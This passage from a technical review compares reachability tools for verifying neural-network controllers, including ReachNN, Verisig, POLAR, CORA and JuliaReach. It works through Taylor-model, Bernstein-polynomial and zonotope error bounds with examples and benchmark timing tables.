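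The tiny error for ReLU suggests that no neuron switches within the box. If so, the controller is linear there, and a Bernstein polynomial reproduces a linear function exactly. This does not make ReachNN's bound tighter, because its first term depends only on L and the size of the cells. Sherlock's bound can be tighter, because it is computed from the actual difference between the network and its polynomial.

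A large L can also stop the analysis. For a pendulum on a cart, a controller with a computed L of 874.5 made the error bound too large by the tenth control period. Huang and colleagues trained a replacement with an L of 14.7, and the enclosure became much tighter. The system has four state variables, so at equal precision and box size, the original controller would need about 12.5 million times as many samples as the replacement.

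### What ReachNN* changed

ReachNN* (2020) uses the same polynomials and bounds but evaluates the samples in parallel on a graphics card. It can also retrain the controller to reduce L, and it checks for unsafe regions as well as goals. In their paper on the tool, Fan, Huang and colleagues report that it ran 7 to 422 times as fast as the original. Some of the results, with times in seconds, are:

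| Benchmark and controller | ReachNN | ReachNN* | ReachNN* after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ReLU | 3,184, verified | 26, verified | – |
| 1, tanh | 543, unknown | 76, unknown | 70, verified |
| 2, tanh | 642, unknown | 71, unknown | 69, verified |
| 6, ReLU | 7,842, verified | 1,126, verified | 12, verified |
| 6, sigmoid | 32,499, no | 77, no | – |
| 6, mixed | 10,032, verified | 1,410, verified | 674, verified |

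The 422-fold speed-up is for the sigmoid controller in benchmark 6, where neither version found a proof. The two properties that ReachNN* proved in that benchmark took about a seventh of the original time. The papers also list different error settings for several cases, so the graphics card may not account for the whole speed-up.

Faster hardware does not reduce the number of samples or tighten the bound. Every unknown result in the table remained unknown until the controller changed.

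Fan, Huang and colleagues describe the retraining in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. A new network learns to imitate the original's outputs on sampled states, so the original training data are not needed. Training aims both to match those outputs and to reduce L. When the two aims favour similar changes to the weights, the method moves in a direction between them. When they conflict, it gives priority to one and removes the part of the change that would directly work against the other. Once the imitation error is small enough, priority shifts to reducing L.

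To measure the effect of L, they trained several controllers for the system in benchmark 1:

| Tool and controller type | L | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN, ReLU and tanh | 9.34 | verified | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN, ReLU and tanh | 100 | unknown | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN, ReLU and tanh | 390 | unknown after 5 periods | 13 hours |
| Sherlock, ReLU | 8.3 | verified | 6 s |
| Sherlock, ReLU | 50 | verified | 6 s |
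| Sherlock, ReLU | 93.6 | verified | 6 s |

Sherlock's running time did not change, which is consistent with its error bound not depending on L. Verisig does not use L either, but its computed sets also grew faster for controllers with a larger L. The comparison is inexact because each tool used a different type of controller and Sherlock's largest L was well below ReachNN's.

In a second test, a car had to drive through a corridor and around an obstacle. The original controller had an L of 244.3, and ReachNN returned "unknown" after 13 hours. After retraining reduced L to 13.1, ReachNN proved in 4,657 seconds that the car reaches the target without a collision. But the new controller turned the car more slowly and brought it closer to the obstacle.

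A proof after retraining applies only to the new controller, so the user has to deploy that controller and check that it still performs well in ways the proof does not cover. The table of ReachNN* results leaves out retraining time, which averaged 245 seconds in the experiments. For the ReLU controller in benchmark 6, retraining and verification together would take about 257 seconds, compared with 1,126 seconds to verify the original.

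Wang and colleagues argue that methods that approximate the whole network at once cannot handle more than a few dimensions, because they have to sample the input space. They consider these methods superseded by newer ones that work through the network layer by layer. The criticism fits ReachNN better than Sherlock, which uses samples only to fit its polynomial. Dutta and colleagues also applied their method to a quadrotor model with 17 state variables, although the box of initial states was at most 0.01 wide.

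Wang and colleagues did not test Sherlock or ReachNN*. But *POLAR* (2021), the paper on their tool's predecessor, reports substantially better results than ReachNN* on mountain car, a common reinforcement-learning benchmark. POLAR still uses Bernstein polynomials, but for single neurons instead of the whole network.

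## Carrying Taylor models through the controller: Verisig and POLAR

Verisig and POLAR start from a Taylor model of the current state, written in terms of the initial state, and carry it through the network layer by layer until it becomes a Taylor model of the control input. Sherlock and ReachNN instead approximate the whole network at once. Verisig and POLAR do not sample the network's input space, so they avoid the growth in samples that limits ReachNN to a few state variables.

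### Verisig: turning the network into a hybrid system

Verisig relies on a property of the sigmoid s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a fixed input x, let g(t) = s(tx). Then

dg/dt = x · g(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2 and g(1) = s(x)

A tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations can therefore evaluate a sigmoid by solving this equation over one unit of artificial time. With x = 1, g starts at 0.5 and initially rises at a rate of 0.25. It reaches 0.622 at t = 0.5 and s(1) = 0.731 at t = 1. For tanh, the equation is dh/dt = x(1 − h²), and h starts at 0.

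In practice x is uncertain, so it becomes another variable, with a derivative of zero. The enclosure of g is then a polynomial in x. A single third-order expansion gives 0.5 + x/4 − x³/48 at t = 1, which is at most 0.003 below the true value for x between 0.9 and 1.1. Since x is a polynomial in the initial state, the control's dependence on the state is preserved through the activation function.

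Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, apply this to every neuron and obtain a hybrid system, in which each layer has its own mode (one of the differential equations between which the system switches). The analysis of one control period goes as follows:

1. On entering a layer's mode, the system computes the weighted sum x for each neuron and sets each g to 1/2.
2. The equations of all neurons in the layer run side by side for one unit of artificial time.
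3. The system jumps to the mode of the next layer.
4. After the last layer, which is usually linear, the result becomes the control input, and the plant's own equation runs for one control period.

The plant's variables stay constant during the first three steps because, in the model, the controller computes its output instantly. Flow* can analyse the network and the plant as one system, even if the plant is hybrid.

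ReLU does not fit this scheme because the derivative of ReLU(tx) with respect to t is ReLU(x), so the equation would contain the function it is meant to replace. A hybrid system could use separate modes for positive and negative inputs, but every unstable neuron could double the number of cases.

The amount of computation depends on the network's depth and width. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. In the first ReachNN benchmark, the controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and runs for 35 control periods. Flow* would have to solve a 40-variable system 70 times for the network, in addition to solving the two-variable plant.

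Ivanov and colleagues measured how verification time grows with network size by training progressively larger networks for mountain car, in which an underpowered car must drive up a hill. They compared Verisig with a mixed-integer program that replaces each sigmoid with linear pieces. At similar precision, the mixed-integer solver was faster on small networks and on networks with few layers, but its time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

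The Verisig paper also proves that reachability for a sigmoid network alone is decidable if the network has one hidden layer, interval inputs and weights that meet some technical conditions. For deeper networks, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

### Verisig 2.0: keeping the remainder small

A version of Verisig from 2020 already dropped the artificial time. For each neuron, it bounds the input, expands the activation function in a Taylor series around the middle of that range and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem. For a sigmoid with inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, this gives

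0.7311 + 0.1966(x − 1) − 0.0454(x − 1)²

with an error below 0.00001. Integration from t = 0 needs a higher order or several short steps to match this.

With this approach, the remainder can grow quickly from layer to layer. Applying a nonlinear function to a Taylor model p + I gives products of p and I, and the tool replaces p in these products with an interval. A loose interval therefore enlarges the new remainder. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, uses two techniques from the analysis of differential equations to slow this growth.

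**Preconditioning** rotates the coordinates before the tool encloses a set in a box. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs x₁ = z₁ + 0.1z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − 0.1z₂, where z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1. The possible pairs (x₁, x₂) form a thin strip of area 0.8 along the diagonal. The smallest box that contains the strip and has sides parallel to the axes has area 4.84, but a box rotated by 45 degrees fits the strip exactly.

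To find the rotation, Verisig 2.0 writes the linear part of the Taylor model as a matrix M and factors it as M = QR, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and R is upper triangular. It passes only Q through the activation functions and recombines the result with the rest of the Taylor model. It repeats this in every layer. Flow* uses the same idea for the plant.

**Shrink wrapping** removes a remainder that has already become large. In the recurring example, the plant moves x to x + 0.5u and the controller is u = −x. If the current state is x = z ± 0.1, with z between −1 and 1, ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic gives 0.5z ± 0.15 for the next state, because it treats the errors in x and u as unrelated. The polynomial part halves in each period while the remainder grows by half. After ten periods, the polynomial part is below 0.001 and the remainder is ±5.8. To keep the total error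 small, the tool must therefore track how earlier errors affect both x and u, as well as pass on a relation between them.

Shrink wrapping replaces z ± 0.1 with 1.1w, where w is a new variable between −1 and 1. This describes the same set but moves all the uncertainty into the polynomial part, where it cancels correctly. After ten periods, the computed range is ±0.0011.

With several state variables, the replacement in Verisig 2.0 is a box with one new variable for each dimension. The box does not preserve the relations between the state variables, so replacing too often adds error. Verisig 2.0 makes the replacement only when the remainder is larger than 10⁻⁶ and makes up more than 1% of the total range.

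Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so Verisig 2.0 can also process them in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on ten benchmarks with 17 controllers, all of them with sigmoid or tanh. Some of the results, with times in seconds, are:

| Benchmark | Controller | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 40 | 49 | unknown | 69 |
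| 5 | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| 5 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 48 | 168 | unknown | unknown |
| 6 | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Adaptive cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | unknown | crash |
| Mountain car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | – |
| Mountain car | sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | unknown | – |
| Quadrotor with planner | tanh, 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | – |
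| Small racing car | tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | – |

Here "2 × 20" means two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the numbered benchmarks come from the ReachNN paper. The Verisig column appears to refer to the 2020 version, so these results mainly measure the effect of preconditioning, shrink wrapping and parallel computation.

Verisig 2.0 proved 16 of the 17 properties, Verisig proved 11, and NNV proved none of the 13 it could run on. No tool could prove the property for the tanh controller in benchmark 2. For the racing car, whose controller reads 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner, the proof took under an hour instead of more than 14.

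The paper reports speed-ups of up to 21 times over Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN*, both measured on 40 cores. On one core, the speed-ups in the same two cases are about 5 and 161 times. Verisig was still faster on the smaller mountain car controller, and ReachNN* was faster on the sigmoid controller in benchmark 5.

### POLAR: Bernstein polynomials for single neurons

Verisig 2.0 still needs activation functions with derivatives. POLAR removes this restriction by using Bernstein polynomials, as ReachNN does, but for one neuron at a time. An activation function has a single input, so a polynomial of degree k needs only k + 1 evaluations, regardless of how many variables the controller reads. For each layer, POLAR does the following:

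1. Multiply the incoming Taylor model by the weights and add the constant vector.
2. Bound each neuron's input.
3. Approximate each activation function with a polynomial on that range and prove an error bound.
4. Substitute the Taylor model into the polynomial and add the error to the remainder.

In ReachNN's ReLU example, where inputs lie between −1 and 1, the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is again (x + 1)²/4, and its error is at most 0.25.

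The first published version of POLAR bounded the error by sampling, with the same formula as ReachNN. That gives an interval at least 0.25 wide on each side of the polynomial. But ReLU is convex, and a Bernstein polynomial never lies below a convex function. The true value is therefore between 0 and 0.25 below the polynomial, and the gap is largest at x = 0. The full version of *POLAR* uses this fact to shift the polynomial down by half the gap:

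ReLU(x) = (x + 1)²/4 − 0.125, plus or minus 0.125

The remainder is half as wide as the narrowest that sampling can give, and the tool computes it without samples. The same formula works for any degree and any range that contains zero, because the largest gap is always the polynomial's value at zero. If the neuron is stable, the tool uses x or 0, which introduces no error.

In the example controller u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), the quadratic terms of the two ReLU polynomials cancel, leaving u = −x ± 0.25. The closed loop's next state, x + 0.5u, is then 0.5x ± 0.125, so it lies between −0.625 and 0.625. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, and the zonotope analysis gave −0.75 to 0.75. At degree 1, POLAR's formula produces the same enclosure of a ReLU as the zonotope does.

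The conference version of *POLAR* describes the method as interpolation and claims that a polynomial of degree k agrees with the function at k + 1 points. The ReLU example contradicts this, since the polynomial is 0.25 at x = 0, where ReLU is 0. The mistake does not affect soundness, because the tool proves the error bound separately.

### Choosing between Taylor and Bernstein

An early draft of *POLAR* used Bernstein polynomials for every neuron. The tool in that draft failed on the sigmoid controller in benchmark 2, which Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN* could both verify. One cause was that the tool simplified its polynomials by dropping their highest terms. This leaves a good lower-degree polynomial in the Taylor case, but a lower-degree Bernstein polynomial usually needs new coefficients, so dropping terms can leave a large remainder.

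Later versions compute both the Taylor and Bernstein polynomials for each smooth activation function and keep the one with the smaller remainder after substitution. Comparing their errors before substitution can lead to the wrong choice. In an example from the full paper, the input to a sigmoid already has an uncertainty of ±0.1. The Taylor polynomial has the smaller approximation error, at most 0.0002, but after substitution the paper reports a remainder of about ±0.047 for it and ±0.025 for the Bernstein polynomial.

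The first of these figures looks almost twice as large as it should be. The Taylor polynomial has a slope of about 0.25, which turns an uncertainty of ±0.1 into ±0.025, and the other terms add less than 0.001. The Bernstein polynomial has a slightly lower slope, so it still does better, but only by about 2%.

### Symbolic remainders

The wrapping effect also occurs inside the network if the tool stores the remainder as a box after each layer. Suppose two errors e₁ and e₂ each lie within ±1, and a layer replaces them with e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Both results lie within ±2. If the tool stores this box and applies a second layer with the same weights, it computes bounds of ±4. But the two layers together turn the errors into 2e₁ and 2e₂, which lie within ±2. After ten such layers, the boxes reach ±1,024, while the true range is ±32.

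POLAR avoids this by keeping the original box, multiplying the matrices first, and computing an interval only when needed. This works only for the linear part of each activation polynomial, so POLAR must still bound the nonlinear terms in every layer. The computation also grows with the square of the number of layers. At the network's output, POLAR turns the symbolic remainder into an ordinary interval, so symbolic remainders in the network cannot stop errors from building up from one control period to the next. However, the technique was originally a method for differential equations and can serve the same purpose in the plant.

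The early draft compares the techniques on a small all-sigmoid network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. With ordinary Taylor models, the remainder reached about 10²³ in the first hidden layer, although a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. With Bernstein polynomials, the remainder at the output was ±0.132, and adding symbolic remainders reduced it to ±0.069.

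A larger test used a quadrotor with twelve state variables, three control inputs and a sigmoid controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The table gives the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 control periods, with the running time in brackets:

| Initial range | Order | Taylor only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 3 | 0.00052 (273 s) | 0.00050 (274 s) | 0.000065 (251 s) | 0.000065 (251 s) |
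| ±0.1 | 2 | unknown | 0.010 (325 s) | 0.0023 (319 s) | 0.0011 (289 s) |
| ±0.2 | 3 | 0.0090 (721 s) | 0.0078 (670 s) | 0.0019 (412 s) | 0.0016 (394 s) |
| ±0.4 | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 0.037 (1,271 s) |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. They also tend to save time, because a smaller computed set takes less work to carry through the next period. Bernstein polynomials matter mainly when the set is large. Even for the largest initial range, POLAR used them for only about 3% of the neurons, but it could not finish without them.

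The table also shows that larger initial sets take longer. At order 4 with both techniques, the time rises from 270 seconds for ±0.05 to 1,271 seconds for ±0.4. Network size affected the time less in tests with two to five layers of 64 to 200 neurons.

### POLAR against the older tools

The full POLAR paper compares the tool with Sherlock, ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0 on 28 controllers. Twenty-four of them come from the six ReachNN benchmarks, each with four types of controller. POLAR proved all 28 properties and was the fastest tool on every one. The paper reports an average speed-up of 8 times over the next fastest tool and a maximum of 71 times.

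Sherlock proved all six properties with ReLU controllers in 3 to 143 seconds, compared with 1 to 19 for POLAR. Verisig 2.0 proved 13 of the 16 properties it could attempt. On the quadrotor, it needed more than five hours for the first three control periods, and in the fourth its remainder for the control input reached 10¹⁵. ReachNN* could not run three of the larger benchmarks because it supports only controllers with a single output.

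### The POLAR-Express comparison of 2023

POLAR-Express (Wang et al., 2023) is a faster version of POLAR. It includes the tighter error bound for ReLU and can process the neurons in a layer in parallel. With the ReLU controller in benchmark 5, it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for POLAR, and produced a tighter flowpipe.

Parallel computation helps only when there is enough work to divide. On the twelve-variable quadrotor, 12 threads cut the total time from 1,007 to 529 seconds. On benchmark 1 with a ReLU controller, using 12 threads raised the time from 0.17 to 0.62 seconds, because managing the threads took longer than the calculation.

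Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives, including a simple combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* that passes on only the range of the control input. The next table covers the six small benchmarks, which have two to four state variables. A result counts as decided if the tool proved or disproved the property.

| Tool | Controllers tested | Decided | Time per decided case |
|---|---|---|---|
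| POLAR-Express | 24 | 24 | 0.15 to 4.2 s |
| CORA | 24 | 22 | 0.9 to 8.6 s |
| JuliaReach | 24 | 16 | 17 to 20 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | 12 | 11 | 4.6 to 93 s |
| RINO | 12 | 10 | 0.1 to 6.5 s |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 24 | 2 | 140 to 161 s |
| NNV | 24 | 0 | – |

Verisig 2.0 and RINO ran only on the sigmoid and tanh controllers.

The larger benchmarks separate the tools more clearly. Times are in seconds:

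| Benchmark (network inputs) | Controller | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (2) | sigmoid and tanh, 2 × 16 | 3.1 | 70 | – | – | crash |
| Adaptive cruise control (6) | tanh, 3 × 20 | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | unknown | 10 |
| Spacecraft docking (6) | tanh, 2 × 64 | 45.5 | unknown | 33.5 | 37.3 | crash |
| Attitude control (6) | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 8.6 | unknown | 1.9 | 19.9 | 121 |
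| Quadrotor with planner (6) | tanh, 2 × 20 | 13 | 961 | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor (12) | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 529 | unknown | unknown | unknown | crash |

α,β-CROWN with Flow* and NNV proved none of these properties. In the quadrotor with a planner, the network selects one of a finite set of control actions, which makes the system hybrid. Only POLAR-Express, Verisig 2.0 and the α,β-CROWN combination could handle it, and the last of these returned "unknown" after three hours.

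On the twelve-variable quadrotor, Verisig 2.0 ran for almost five hours and failed in the first control period. NNV also failed after one period, and the α,β-CROWN combination failed after three. JuliaReach covered 25 periods before its computed set grew uncontrollably.

POLAR-Express was the only tool that handled every benchmark, but CORA was faster on docking and attitude control, and RINO was faster on several of the small benchmarks. The results support Wang and colleagues' argument that functional enclosures handle difficult closed loops better than pure ranges do, since the two tools that only joined network ranges to a plant analysis decided almost none of the benchmarks. But some range tools did better than a functional tool on particular benchmarks. CORA and JuliaReach, which they classify as range tools, both verified docking and attitude control, while the functional tool Verisig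 2.0 failed on both.

### How far to trust these figures

Wang and colleagues chose the settings for all the tools, including their own, so experts in the other tools might have got better results from them. The figures for CORA and JuliaReach need to be read with particular care.

CORA's computed sets for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated trajectories, which Wang and colleagues describe as a soundness problem. They report the same problem for benchmark 5, where CORA's simulations also differed from those of the other tools. The model in CORA may have differed from the one in the other tools, so the cause could as easily be a mismatch in the set-up as an error in the reachability algorithm. Either way, CORA's three decided cases in benchmark 5 are doubtful.

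JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up. Wang and colleagues timed the first run instead, and found that memory allocation took the most time. Julia also compiles code when it first runs, which probably helps explain why JuliaReach needed 17 to 20 seconds for nearly every small benchmark. Most of this delay occurs only once per session, so it matters more to a user who runs one analysis than to someone who runs hundreds.

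Times from different papers are not comparable either. According to Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express on a single thread is identical to POLAR when the controller has no ReLU. But the adaptive cruise control benchmark took 312 seconds in the POLAR paper and 4.5 seconds on one thread in Wang and colleagues' paper, on a computer with the same basic specifications, so the settings, the code or the problem itself must have changed.

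Even the verdicts on the same benchmark differ between papers. In the POLAR paper, POLAR and ReachNN* proved the property for benchmark 3 with a controller that mixes ReLU and sigmoid. In the later comparison, POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all disproved it. For benchmark 4, the goal regions in the Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express papers do not overlap, which explains why Verisig 2.0 proved the property with both smooth controllers in one paper and disproved it in the other. Results for benchmarks with the same name are therefore comparable only if the initial set, goal region, number of control periods and controller file all match.

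### What has changed since 2023

Several of the tools that POLAR-Express outperformed have since improved. CORA verified a quadrotor in the 2026 competition. This is a different problem from the one above, but it has the same number of state variables and a controller of the same size, so CORA can now handle a system of that size. The JuliaReach figures predate the rewrite of its Taylor-model libraries.

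The poor results of α,β-CROWN with Flow* are also an unreliable predictor of CROWN-Reach's performance. CROWN-Reach also combines CROWN bounds with Flow*, but it verified the competition's quadrotor.

POLAR entered the competition in 2022, but neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig 2.0 was among the four tools in 2026, so the 2026 results do not show whether POLAR-Express would still lead. POLAR-Express's main limitation in 2023 was the number of state variables, because the polynomials gain terms with each one. Wang and colleagues also expected difficulty with long control periods and long time horizons, since both make it harder to track how the current state depends on the initial one.

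## Joining network bounds to plant sets: NNV, CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax

NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach all run a network step and a plant step in each control period, but they differ in how they pass the control set from one to the other. immrax has no such transfer because it treats the controller and the plant as a single differential equation.

A system with one state and one ReLU is enough to compare the handovers:

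dx/dt = u, with u = −ReLU(x₀) for one control period of 0.5, and x₀ between −1 and 1

Over one period, the controller halves positive states and leaves negative states unchanged, so the true range after that period is −1 to 0.5.

### NNV: a separate set of control inputs

NNV represents the current states as a star set and passes it through the network using either the exact or the approximate method. For a nonlinear plant, it then uses CORA and HyST, a program that translates hybrid-system models between formats, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe in the 2025 competition report.

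The plant analysis receives the control as a set of possible inputs, with no record of which state produces which input. In the example, the exact range of u is −1 to 0. If NNV treats this plant like a nonlinear one, it pairs every state with every input, and the computed range for the next state x + 0.5u is −1.5 to 1. The lower end comes from pairing x = −1 with u = −1, although the controller outputs 0 at x = −1. The error accumulates, and after ten periods the computed range is −6 to 1, while the true range is −1 to 0.001.

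In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) call this the input-output approach. They explain that it treats the controller as an adversary that may choose the worst input at every state, so the analysis does not account for any stabilising effect the controller has on the plant.

NNV loses the relation between x and u when it passes on the network's output as a separate set. The relation is available inside the network analysis, because an output star set can use the same coefficients as the input star set.

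In a closed loop, the number of star sets from an exact analysis also grows with each control period. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) note in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* that tools have to merge these sets using convex hulls or boxes, which often makes the resulting set considerably larger.

Splitting the initial set recovers some of the link between states and inputs, because a narrow set of states produces a narrow set of inputs. If the user divides the example's initial range into eight equal parts, the union of the eight results is −1 to 0.625. CORA gets the same range from a single run.

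### CORA: shared factors for state and control

CORA stores the states, the control inputs and the plant's flowpipe as polynomial zonotopes, so it never has to change the type of set. Kochdumper's team built the method into CORA in 2022. For each neuron, it does the following:

1. Multiply the incoming set by the weights and add the constant.
2. Compute a quick interval bound [l, u] on the neuron's input.
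3. Choose a quadratic function a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ that approximates the activation function on this interval.
4. Apply the quadratic to the set, which gives another polynomial zonotope.
5. Bound the difference between the quadratic and the activation function, and add it as an independent error.

For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, one of CORA's formulas gives the quadratic 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. The true value lies between 0 and 0.25 below it, so CORA can write

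ReLU(x) = 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125, plus or minus 0.125

This is the same enclosure that POLAR gets from a Bernstein polynomial of degree 2.

For the plant step, CORA treats the control u as an additional state variable with du/dt = 0, so the starting set must describe x and u together. CORA computed the polynomial zonotope for u from the one for x, so both contain the same factors. A special product operation keeps these factors in common, whereas an ordinary product would again allow every pairing of x and u.

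In the example, let x = α, with α between −1 and 1. The control is then

u = −0.25α² − 0.5α − 0.125, plus or minus 0.125

and the next state x + 0.5u is

−0.125α² + 0.75α − 0.0625, plus or minus 0.0625

This lies between −1 and 0.625. The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is 0.125 too high. The quick interval bound from step 2 would give an upper bound of 0.75 for the same set, because it treats α² and α as unrelated. So the stored set can be tighter than the bounds a user computes from it.

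The product operation also lets the state and control share error terms from earlier steps. In the Verisig 2.0 example, with u = −x and x = z ± 0.1, ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic gave 0.5z ± 0.15 for the next state. A polynomial zonotope can store the error as 0.1β, with its own factor β. The control is then −z − 0.1β, so the errors partly cancel and the next state is 0.5z + 0.05β. Kochdumper and colleagues give this as one reason polynomial zonotopes avoid the rapid remainder growth observed in Taylor-model tools.

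#### Where CORA loses information

CORA loses part of the link when it multiplies an independent error by another term. For example, squaring α + 0.1β produces a term in αβ, and CORA replaces αβ with a new factor unrelated to α or β. It could keep the exact product, but the computation would take longer.

The number of generators can also grow quickly. A quadratic function turns a set with 10 dependent generators into one with up to 65, and a second layer could produce up to 2,210, before CORA combines terms with identical powers. For deep networks, Kochdumper's team recommends reducing the number of generators after each layer, which discards some relations. A linear approximation is an alternative that adds no quadratic terms. For the ACAS Xu networks, the team used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest.

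#### Choosing and refining the approximation

CORA can obtain the quadratic in several ways, and the best choice depends on the neuron:

- The closed formula for ReLU usually gave tighter results than regression in the team's experiments. It works best when the input range is roughly symmetric about zero. For inputs between −1 and 9, its error range is about 1.87 wide, compared with 0.9 for a straight line.
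- Regression fits the quadratic to ten samples of the activation function. It usually worked better than a Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh.
- A Taylor expansion around the middle of the range is available for sigmoid and tanh.
- A straight line gives the zonotope enclosure described earlier.

A tool can also compute several of these and keep the one with the smallest error. In the one-ReLU example, regression with ten evenly spaced samples puts the next state between −1.04 and 0.54. This range is slightly narrower than the one from the closed formula, but its lower end is no longer exact.

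The samples don't weaken the proof, because CORA bounds the error separately. For ReLU, it computes the largest and smallest errors with a formula. For sigmoid and tanh, it evaluates the error on a fine grid and uses limits on the slope to bound the error between grid points. This resembles ReachNN's sampling, but CORA does it for one neuron at a time.

In 2022 the team left open how a tool should decide which layers need a quadratic approximation. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA can now automatically refine the approximations of individual neurons to tighten the enclosure. Users therefore have one less setting to tune by hand, but each refinement adds computation.

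### JuliaReach: from Taylor models to zonotopes and back

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert in both directions in every control period. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, designed the conversions so that the network and plant analyses can stay almost unchanged. One period goes as follows:

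1. Enclose the Taylor model of the current state in a zonotope.
2. Pass this zonotope through the network to obtain a zonotope of control inputs.
3. Simplify the result and convert it to a Taylor model.
4. Join the control's new Taylor model to the state's original one.
5. Run the plant analysis on the combined model for one period.

#### The conversion

Step 1 usually enlarges the set, because a zonotope cannot be curved. JuliaReach keeps the constant and linear terms exactly and replaces the nonlinear terms and the remainder with a box. The paper's example has two variables x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and no remainder:

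p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²

p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

Each quadratic term lies between 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope is therefore centred at (2.0, 1.5). Two generators, (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8), come from the linear terms, and two more, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), describe the box.

The authors call a zonotope of this form structured: it has one unrestricted generator for each dimension, and one parallel to each axis. A structured zonotope converts back to a Taylor model exactly. The unrestricted generators become linear terms, and the box becomes the remainder:

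p₁ = 2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂, plus or minus 0.3

p₂ = 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂, plus or minus 0.3

The conversion loses precision. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the original model gives exactly 1.7 for the first component, but the converted one allows any value from 1.7 to 2.3.

A network's output zonotope usually has many more generators than this, so JuliaReach has to merge them until the zonotope is structured, and this merging can enlarge it again.

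#### What JuliaReach keeps and what it loses

Only the network analysis uses the zonotope from step 1, while the plant analysis continues with the original Taylor model of the state. Curved relations between position and velocity, for example, therefore pass unchanged into the next period. If the controller has several outputs, their Taylor models also keep linear relations between them. Schilling and colleagues warn that the error would grow very quickly with a simpler method that encloses everything in a box at each period.

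The link between state and control does not survive in the published algorithm, because the Taylor model of the control has variables of its own. In the one-ReLU example, the zonotope analysis gives

u = −0.25 − 0.5γ, plus or minus 0.25

where γ lies between −1 and 1. If the tool recorded that γ is the same variable as the α in x = α, the next state would lie between −1 and 0.75. With γ as a new variable, every pairing is possible again, and the range is −1.5 to 1.25. This is even wider than the result from the exact range of u, because the zonotope allows control inputs up to 0.5 that the network never produces.

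JuliaReach is functional for the state and closer to a range method for the control, which may explain why other researchers disagree on how to classify it. Wang and colleagues count it among the range methods, while Jafarpour and colleagues list it as a functional method. Schilling and co-authors also name lost dependencies as JuliaReach's main bottleneck in the 2022 CORA paper.

Splitting can make up for the loss. On a simple model of a car with four state variables, JuliaReach's final set fit within the goal region in three variables but was slightly too large in the fourth. Schilling and colleagues divided one position variable into three ranges and the steering angle into eight, and proved the property with the resulting 24 runs.

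### Exact and inexact conversions

These are the conversions that the tools in this report need or could use:

| From | To | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | star set or polynomial zonotope | nothing |
| Taylor model | polynomial zonotope | nothing |
| Taylor model | zonotope | the shape of the nonlinear terms |
| Structured zonotope | Taylor model | nothing |
| Zonotope with many generators | Taylor model | some relations between variables, when the tool merges generators |
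| Star set | box | all relations between variables |
| Two parallel linear bounds | Taylor model | nothing |
| Two linear bounds with different slopes | Taylor model | the narrow parts of the gap between them |

An exact conversion preserves the set itself but can still break its link to another set. In JuliaReach, the conversion of the control set from a structured zonotope to a Taylor model is exact, but the new variables no longer refer to the state. Anyone who connects two tools should therefore check whether the variables keep their identity, as well as whether the shape is right.

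### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds inside a Taylor model

CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it obtains the control from linear bounds on the network. Sasaki and colleagues report that it combines these bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models. They describe a paper on the details as in preparation, so the steps below are a reconstruction of how such a combination can work:

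1. Enclose the current states in a box and run CROWN on it to get a pair of linear bounds.
2. Write the pair as one linear function plus a constant error, u = ax + b ± e.
3. Substitute the Taylor model of the state for x. The result is a Taylor model of the control in terms of the initial state.
4. Let Flow* enclose the plant's solutions for one period.

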